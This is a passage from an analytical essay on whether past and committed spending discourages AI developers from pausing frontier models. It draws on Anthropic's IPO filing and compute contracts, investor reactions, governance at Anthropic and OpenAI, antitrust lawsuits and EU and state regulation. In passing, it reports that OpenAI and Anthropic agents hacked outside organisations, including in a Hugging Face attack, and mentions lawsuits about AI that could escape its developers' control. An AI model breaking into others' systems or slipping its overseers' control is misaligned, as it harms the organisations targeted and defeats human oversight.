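Past investment might also make people too optimistic about a project, which could do more damage than a simple reluctance to stop. Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who read that it was 90% complete gave an average of 41%, compared with 34% for those who read that it was only a proposal. If investment made AI developers similarly optimistic about safety, it would distort the evidence they use to decide whether precaution is needed. In the earlier worked example, a manager who mistook a 5% risk for a 3% risk would finish the project when abandoning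 it would be better. But the students were judging profits, and people who are optimistic about profits aren't necessarily optimistic about safety.

In nearly all these studies, the decision-maker or the company bears the loss, but an AI disaster would mostly hurt other people. Ethan Meyers and colleagues came closer to that situation in 2019, when they found that sunk costs also distort moral judgement. People were more willing to continue a harmful action if someone had already invested in it.

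In a much older role-play, described in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, J. Scott Armstrong asked groups to decide what a company should do about Panalba, a dangerous drug it was already selling. None of the 57 control groups was willing to withdraw it, and 79% took active steps to keep it on the market. When Armstrong described that decision in a questionnaire, 97% of respondents called it irresponsible. He thought the role of manager leads people to do harm they would otherwise condemn. He did not vary how much the company had already spent, so managers might resist withdrawing a dangerous AI model even if it had cost very little to build.

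## What company filings and markets show about the investment

In most of these experiments, people were deciding about money they had already spent, whereas Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing than it has spent so far. Its computing bill was $7.33 billion in 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that by 30 September 2026 the company had promised $895.4 billion, almost all of it for data centres and chips. That is nearly seven times the $132 billion it then held in cash and short-term investments.

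The figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added the total in an amendment on 2 November. The company would still owe most of this money even if its managers ignored sunk costs, as economists recommend, so committed costs are a larger problem for it than sunk costs.

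### Why the reported totals differ

Before Anthropic published its own total, journalists had reported several lower ones, because they counted different agreements.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, without cancellable or planned contracts |
| $475 billion | Probably the six cloud agreements in the October filing |
| $518 billion | Agreements with six partners in a September draft |
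| $782–807 billion | Every deal named in the October filing, plus an estimate for further Google chips |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total at 30 September, without those further Google chips |

The New Republic takes the $475 billion figure from the *Wall Street Journal*. Neither article gives a breakdown, but the filing's agreements with Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda add up to $475.8 billion. If that is the basis, the figure leaves out the largest commitment, $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom. The estimate of roughly $800 billion comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which includes those leases and $125–150 billion of Google chips due between 2028 and 2031. That estimate mixes minimum and maximum payments, so it does not measure what Anthropic must pay.

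Even the official total includes about $213.8 billion that Anthropic may never owe, because it depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The remaining $681.6 billion, about three-quarters of the total, is closer to committed cost as defined earlier. Only $69.8 billion of the full total falls due in the first twelve months, and some payments run until 2045.

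The commitments grew while Amodei was calling for slower progress. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report from late September, put the maximum payment to SpaceXAI at $84.5 billion and the minimum payment to Microsoft at $31.4 billion. By the October filing, the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion and the minimum to $44.9 billion. Anthropic can use the extra chips to serve customers, so the new contracts don't contradict his call for pacing. But Anthropic will owe larger payments during any later slowdown.

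### Which payments Anthropic could avoid

The table shows the main agreements in the October filing, using the terms that Tom's Hardware lists.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
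| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't secure its site in time |

In the September draft, Anthropic said about 80% of its planned spending was noncancelable or payable regardless of use. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, together with the Broadcom leases, account for almost exactly that share. The rest was spending on SpaceXAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel, and on the chip maker AMD.

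Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic has bought only $100 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it must still pay the remaining $10 billion of its $110 billion minimum. As Mint describes the contract, the minimum covers the whole period, so buying less for six weeks would cost nothing extra if Anthropic made up the difference later. A permanent cut would be much more expensive.

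Anthropic's commitment to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company, is much less binding. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Although the headline figure is $120.5 billion, Anthropic will then be committed to only about three months of payments at a time, or about $9.3 billion at the full rate.

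If Anthropic stopped renting computing capacity from SpaceX, it would save money but might not slow AI development. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it could use its chips for its own AI products or rent them to others (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX makes the AI model Grok, so a competitor might train on the capacity Anthropic gave up.

Anthropic could also look for another customer to take over chip commitments it can't cancel. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks Google's chips, called TPUs, are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's because they suit a narrower group of users. Anthropic's largest commitment, the Broadcom leases, is for TPUs, so it may be hard to pass on as well as hard to cancel, although the company can still use the chips itself.

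### Debt and money from suppliers

Much of the money for these chips comes from lenders and the companies that sell them. In a $63 billion deal announced on the day of the October filing, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount.

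Suppose Anthropic defaults when $60 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $30 billion. The guarantee from Broadcom, the supplier, raises the lenders' total recovery to $43.5 billion, so Broadcom pays them $13.5 billion and they lose the remaining $16.5 billion. Broadcom and the lenders therefore both have a reason to want Anthropic's revenue to keep growing, whatever Anthropic's managers think about safety.

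Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares) to help pay Broadcom. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments, each tied to a target for computing capacity. A long pause that stopped revenue growth could trigger the higher interest rate, but a short training delay might not affect either arrangement, since Anthropic could keep installing chips and serving customers.

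Amazon and Google have mixed interests in a slowdown. They own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so they lose if it grows more slowly. But they also develop competing models and might gain customers in a slowdown. According to CNA, Anthropic has warned that these overlapping roles create incentives that may not match its interests.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, points out that supplier guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The International Monetary Fund fears that share prices could fall at the same time as debts become harder to repay and promised revenue fails to arrive, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Those would be real losses to the public, unlike the money already spent, so a regulator considering a long halt to AI development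 would have to weigh them against the harm the halt might prevent.

### Other companies' plans

OpenAI's Stargate project is a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, close to the $518 billion in Anthropic's September draft. OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, so it has not committed to the whole amount itself. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June but then put it off, and it has not published a prospectus.

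Google and Meta are also spending heavily on data centres and seeking more capital, but they have large advertising businesses. Substantially all of Anthropic's revenue comes from its AI products, so it would have less other income to rely on if every developer delayed its models equally.

### Paying the bills during a pause

Anthropic tells investors that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warns slower-than-expected growth could leave it short of cash and make defaults more likely. The company says it must increase its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

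Those warnings apply more to a long slowdown than to a short one. On 30 September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines, more than twice the $69.8 billion due over the following year. It raised more in November's share sale. It would also keep earning money from its existing models during a pause, unlike the hypothetical company in the first example. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion and its operating loss at $567 million, so it was close to covering its running costs.

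The bills will grow, however. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered all the capacity. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If a pause held revenue at that level, Anthropic could afford the pause for some time in 2026 but would struggle once the full payments began. A developer that expects to need a long pause would therefore do better to take it before most of its new capacity arrives.

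### Dependence on new models

Anthropic also tells investors that new models drive its revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the September draft, in which the company describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. According to TechCentral.ie, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter.

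This figure may overstate how much Anthropic depends on frequent releases. Customers often switch to a new model because it is available, and many would presumably have kept paying for the old one. A delay puts at risk only the revenue that would go to a rival with a better model. That risk is real because many of the largest customers can cut their spending at any time. Models that anyone can download are on average only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a six-week delay would use up more than a third of that lead.

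Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants its other pacing proposals to apply across the industry. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic does acknowledge that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

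Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced a delay that did not bind other companies, so its statements to investors did not rule out taking limited action on its own. The filing itself had disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

Mowshowitz also reads the business plan as depending on recursive self-improvement, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it. In the same document, Anthropic warns that models built this way could pass on faults that are hard to detect, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate. On this reading, the company expects its future revenue to depend on the activity that might most need precaution, which makes that activity much harder to delay than an ordinary product.

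Anthropic would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover such an incident. As in the earlier worked example, a firm in that position might prefer to finish a model even when society would be better off if it paused.

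### How long the chips last

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect it to be useful. The researchers Kshirsagar and Chen estimate that AI chips last one to three years, while companies' accounts assume five to six. Chips that cost $60 billion reduce profits by $10 billion a year over six years, but by $20 billion a year over three.

Leaving a chip idle is more expensive when its useful life is shorter. A chip idle for six weeks loses about 2% of a six-year life, 4% of a three-year life or 12% of a one-year life. Renting doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Anthropic's Broadcom leases last five years, so if the chips are competitive for only three, Anthropic will keep paying for them for another two. It might still use them to serve customers after they are too slow for training the largest models.

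Chips that wear out or become obsolete quickly tie a company down for less time. Every few years it has to decide whether to replace them, and it can apply precaution before committing the new money. Buildings and power connections last longer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a twenty-year Anthropic lease at a data-centre site in Kentucky. A company that keeps such a site will be tempted to fill it with new chips, even when the old ones no longer tie it down.

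### What six weeks of payments would buy

At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI about $4.3 billion over six weeks ($3.1 billion × 12 × 6/52). Anthropic would owe this amount whether or not it delayed pretraining by six weeks, so the payments are not a cost of the delay, and they would be wasted only if the chips stood idle.

Anthropic could use chips freed by a training delay for other work. It describes its computing power as a single resource shared by all its activities, and says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. Serving customers took less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took about two-thirds. In the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of extra computing power on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones. The freed chips could replace some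 of that extra computing power, so a delay might save money at first.

The free chips could also go to safety research. Wang and Soni report that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in a sample week in July, close to the 5% that Gan's model treats as normal. That share could increase a lot. If the company used all the free chips to serve customers during a delay, it would keep more revenue but produce less safety research, so the cheapest delay for the company isn't necessarily the most useful one for the public.

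A delay costs the company mainly by postponing the extra revenue from its new model. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) cites an estimate from the brokerage GF Securities that Anthropic was earning about $81 billion a year at the end of October. If the new model raised that by 20% from the day of its release, a six-week delay would cost about $1.9 billion in revenue. With a 50% increase, it would cost about $4.7 billion. Both percentages are invented, and neither calculation includes customers who leave permanently because a rival releases something better first.

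The company might also recover some of the cost of the delay. Anthropic warns investors that it may discover a model's dangerous ability only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. If the extra six weeks prevented that, the delay could pay for itself, even if the company's view of its duties to the public stayed the same.

### Whether investors punish caution

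Anthropic's 14-day restriction on new models is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference partly to investors who want new models as quickly as possible. If investors do react badly to caution, share prices should fall when a company announces a delay.

AI shares fell sharply on Wall Street after Amodei called on 12 September for slower progress, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Altman and Musk had agreed with him, which may have made an industry-wide slowdown seem more likely. But Anthropic was not yet listed, so the shares that fell were those of other companies. Chip makers would sell less if every developer slowed down, so their investors could have sold shares even if they thought the plan was good for Anthropic.

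At the end of September, more than two weeks after the essay, Anthropic was still seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. Expectations later fell to around $1.5 trillion, which TechCentral.ie attributes to slower revenue growth. Quarterly growth had dropped from about 145% to about 45%. Investors evidently care a lot about growth, so they might object to a delay long enough to reduce it.

The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. The company's market value increased by about $190 billion. This is strong evidence that a delay does not always make a company's shares collapse, but weak evidence that investors liked the delay.

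*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists three other possible reasons for the rise. There were reports that Anthropic would soon announce something about the security of encryption, and rumours that its November revenue had beaten expectations. The shares also joined global indexes run by the financial company MSCI at the end of the day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy them regardless of their managers' views on AI safety. If the other news would have raised the shares by 20%, the delay could have reduced the rise by four percentage points and still left it at about 16%.

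Anthropic's shares had already climbed 24% by the Friday before the announcement, after falling as low as $73.85 on 25 November, below the $83 at which the company first sold them. Researchers usually compare a share's movement on the day of the news with how it normally moves alongside the rest of the market. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before 30 November, too few to establish what is normal.

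Investors may also have known part of the news already. If the delay disclosed in October concerned the same model, they mainly learned the length of the delay from the November announcement. Share prices react to how news differs from what investors expected, so the price could rise if the delay was shorter than they had feared.

A six-week delay probably has too small an effect on the share price to detect. Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion before the announcement, so if investors had believed that the delay wasted the entire $4.3 billion, the shares should have fallen by only 0.35%, or 32 cents. That would be unnoticeable in a share that can move 16% in a day. A year-long delay would be a much better test of whether investors punish caution, but nobody has tried one since Anthropic's shares began trading.

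Investors might welcome some caution. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, argues that badly behaved models raise doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing. An investor who agreed might prefer a six-week delay to a serious accident that drove away customers or led a government to halt development. This concern gives investors much less reason to support caution when the harm would fall mostly on other people rather than on the company.

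Outside shareholders who disliked the delay could not vote to reverse it, because Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the general voting power. But those shareholders could sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. Mowshowitz expects the company to need even more computing power than it has already ordered, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise the money for it.

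## Law, corporate governance and government policy

Directors, founders, judges and government officials have more power over a frontier project than outside shareholders do. Some of them hesitate to use it because of money already spent or promised, but others would hesitate even if the companies had spent nothing.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Most large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Judges there rarely overturn a decision that directors made honestly and on good information, so a board can delay a dangerous model because an accident would hurt the company. It has less freedom to give up profit purely for the public's sake. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, who had used a takeover defence against eBay,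 a minority shareholder, to protect Craigslist's culture of public service.

Directors have more room in a public benefit corporation, the legal form that both Anthropic and OpenAI's main company use. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the board can pursue shareholders' financial interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic warns investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

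Delaware law lets only shareholders, not the people affected, sue to enforce this balance. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold shares worth at least $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less. A hospital that lost its computers in a cyberattack might sue the company for damages, but it could not sue the directors for giving its interests too little weight. The legal form resembles the weak version of the precautionary principle, since it lets directors act before anyone has proved harm but rarely requires them to.

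Directors have no duty to recover sunk costs in either kind of company. They do have to consider whether a long pause would leave the company unable to make payments it still owes.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic divides control between its board, its founders and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The table shows the powers that Anthropic and later reports describe.

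| Who | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Sets strategy and can replace the chief executive | Must balance profit with the public purpose |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | Cannot dismiss the chief executive or run the company |
| Seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Normally need a majority among themselves |
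| Other employees | Vote on certain matters through a special class of shares | Those shares give them no say in most decisions |
| Public shareholders | Have one vote per share | Lose any general vote on which the founders agree |
| Strategic business partners | Generally have no vote | Can gain influence through contracts |

Suppose the trustees think a training run is too dangerous, but Dario Amodei wants to go ahead. They can't order him to stop, but they can ask the directors they elected to stop the run, and replace any who refuse. The new majority could then delay the run or dismiss Amodei. The founders' 50.1% of the votes would not prevent his dismissal, because they can't use those votes to elect or remove the trust's directors.

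Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust's power would then depend partly on whether employees shared the trustees' fears.

Amodei shares control of the founders' votes with the other six founders. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each of the seven has one vote on how to use their joint share, so four can normally decide. If there is no majority, their share generally follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders. Investors could therefore have more influence when the founders are divided, which is also when a decision about safety is likely to be hardest.

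The founders' special share can lapse after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, followed by a 450-day transition. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic would then divide its board into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies have used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at once.

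Critics have doubted that the trust could resist investors. AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI developers, objected in 2024 that stockholders could apparently override or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Shortly before the share sale, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors end the trust. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, agrees only with qualifications that the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority.

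The trustees can replace directors, but they might not use that power to slow AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

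The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity. This reduces what they personally stand to lose from a pause, but they could still resist one for reasons unrelated to wealth, such as Amodei's fear of authoritarian states, which does not depend on whether Anthropic owns data centres.

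Anthropic's trust structure protects the company's leaders from investors' votes better than from its contractual obligations. Even if the trust replaced every director it elects, Anthropic would still owe Google at least $114.5 billion.

### OpenAI's board against its staff and investors

OpenAI's board tested its legal powers on 17 November 2023 by dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and later set up a business to raise money, but the nonprofit's board still controlled both. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

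Altman returned five days later. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had pressed for his return, as had venture capital firms and OpenAI's employees. Many employees held equity, and the dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Two of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

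People still disagree about why the board acted. It said at the time that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave few details. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that he had withheld information and given the board inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and found that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's and WilmerHale's accounts overlap, since directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them about safety have a reason to dismiss him even if no particular product worries them.

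The episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a board delayed a model, because the directors dismissed Altman, a popular leader, without a detailed public explanation. Staff might have supported the directors more if the directors had asked for a two-month test instead. The episode is better evidence about the limits of legal control, since the board could dismiss Altman but could not have stopped the researchers from taking their knowledge to Microsoft and continuing their work there.

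Sunk costs explain little of the employee revolt against OpenAI's board. The employees were protecting shares they hoped to sell, so they cared about the company's future value. Many were also loyal to Altman or wanted to keep working together. Microsoft had invested heavily, but it could have hired much of the staff if OpenAI had collapsed. A safety-minded board could face the same revolt at a company that had spent little, if investors expected it to become very valuable.

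OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Under the agreement, the foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release. This power is more specific than those of Anthropic's trust, although halting a release does not necessarily stop training or internal use.

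The agreement may not be permanent. A law professor told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the deal. A company that needs new capital to pay for computing has a reason to ask for weaker controls, even if its current shareholders have no vote on them.

### Why an agreement to slow down is a legal risk

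In the stag hunt described earlier, a company slows down if it is confident that its rivals will too. Competitors could most easily provide that confidence by promising each other to slow down, but such a promise can break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when rivals agree to produce less.

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI progress. They say the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal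 agreement* (2026). The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They accuse the companies of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone. They use it as evidence that the companies had already begun to coordinate, whereas game theorists would treat it as a reason for coordination.

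To win, the subscribers have to prove an agreement. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing the frontier, but agreeing with an opinion is different from promising to train more slowly. Companies may also make the same choice independently after watching each other. Private messages in which they exchanged promises about dates or capability levels would be much stronger evidence.

A safety motive might not protect AI companies that had made such promises. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies could try to distinguish a narrow safety standard from a general agreement to do less, but their lawyers would have good reason to worry about the precedent.

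Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so a joint delay could be expensive even if each customer lost only a little. In a hypothetical case where 50 million subscribers each overpaid by $2 a month for a year, they would have lost $1.2 billion and could claim $3.6 billion. One company could have to pay the whole amount.

Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start work on common safety measures. Both could be right, because sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to train the next models. A waiver that covered only conversations might not protect an agreement about the speed of development.

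Existing law partly protects companies that act together. They may jointly ask the government for rules, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the subscribers accept this. A 1984 law reduces the damages that registered research ventures face. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has arranged and approved. The surest protection would be a law requiring every developer to wait, because none would need a promise from the others.

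Antitrust law would make it difficult for AI companies to take precautions together even if they had not invested heavily. Their investments give a court another reason to doubt that safety is their only motive, because companies that slowed down together could save billions of dollars on the next round of chips while customers kept paying for older models.

### Lawsuits that ask judges to stop development

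Other plaintiffs think the same companies are moving too fast. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They are seeking an injunction that would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

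The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe;
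- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers;
- deploying AI that its developer could lose control of.

The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or comfort. California law bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This rule would help the nonprofits most with past incidents, where the companies might otherwise blame agents that acted without instructions.

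The nonprofits first have to show that they can sue. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the four groups claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so this claim has some chance of success.

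Proving that future models would break the law may be harder. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", but that estimate concerns AI as a whole, so a judge couldn't infer from it how dangerous Anthropic's next model would be. The attack on Hugging Face is more concrete evidence, but it supports an order for better containment more directly than an order to stop all progress.

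The proposed order would bind all five companies at once, without an agreement between them, so none would have to fear that the other four would overtake it. The companies can't easily solve that problem themselves. But the order would not cover Chinese developers or any American company that the nonprofits did not sue. A judge would also need a way to measure whether a new model was more capable than an old one, and a developer that was behind on the day of the order would have to stay behind.

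Past investment could influence the judge's decision. When a California court considers a temporary injunction, it weighs how likely the plaintiffs are to win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The companies could point to idle chips and contracts they can't cancel. But the nonprofits are asking to freeze capability at its current level, so the companies could still use those chips to serve customers with existing models. As of 13 November, no judge had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response.

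Several states have also asked for limits, in cases against OpenAI alone.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | In a later motion, no new models without outside oversight |
| Eight states, in separate suits | October | Financial penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
| California | November | Changes to OpenAI's practices, and the surrender of profits from the practices that the state calls risky |

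Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Many of the harms in these suits are more familiar than a loss of control over AI. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of addicting children and collecting their data, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. Many of the eight states' claims echo earlier ones against Meta, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Lawyers can prove an injury to a particular child much more easily than they can prove a chance of human extinction.

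California's case is closer to the danger that worries the nonprofits. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has identified the same challenge and that the state appears to have singled out OpenAI. If OpenAI is right, an order against it alone could leave the public exposed to similar failures at its rivals.

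The demand that OpenAI give up profits could still change its incentives. A company that expected to lose its profits from reckless development would have less reason to hurry. But the threat is a weak deterrent to the worst outcomes, because no court could collect the money after a catastrophe that destroyed the company.

### What European and state rules allow

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of the laws that already apply, divides uses of AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on high-risk uses such as hiring. For some others, including chatbots, companies mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most remaining uses have no special duties.

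These tiers have little to do with the decision to train a frontier model, because they concern what people do with AI. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so at least one public authority can legally remove a frontier model from a large market.

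That power is weaker before release because the Act generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. However, much of the danger now arises during training and internal use. Bot Mutiny summarises a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

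The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The law thus treats existing products more gently than new ones. This transition period protects companies from having to rework a finished model at once, as well as customers who rely on it. It can also reward a developer for releasing a model just before the duties begin. It has little effect on later precaution, because each new model has to comply from the start.

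In 2026 the EU also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, which had been due to begin that August. They will now begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That problem would have existed even if the companies had invested nothing, though industry also wanted more time. The postponement does not let a developer train a frontier model that the Act would otherwise have forbidden.

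American state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. An earlier California bill would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models even though smaller ones could also be dangerous.

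Companies can use their past spending as a legal argument against regulation. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI claimed in court that the requirement takes its trade secrets without compensation. According to LawAI, a research group, the company relied partly on its "reasonable investment-backed expectations". Courts decide whether a regulation goes so far that the government must pay the owner by considering how much value the owner loses, the character of the regulation, and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested.

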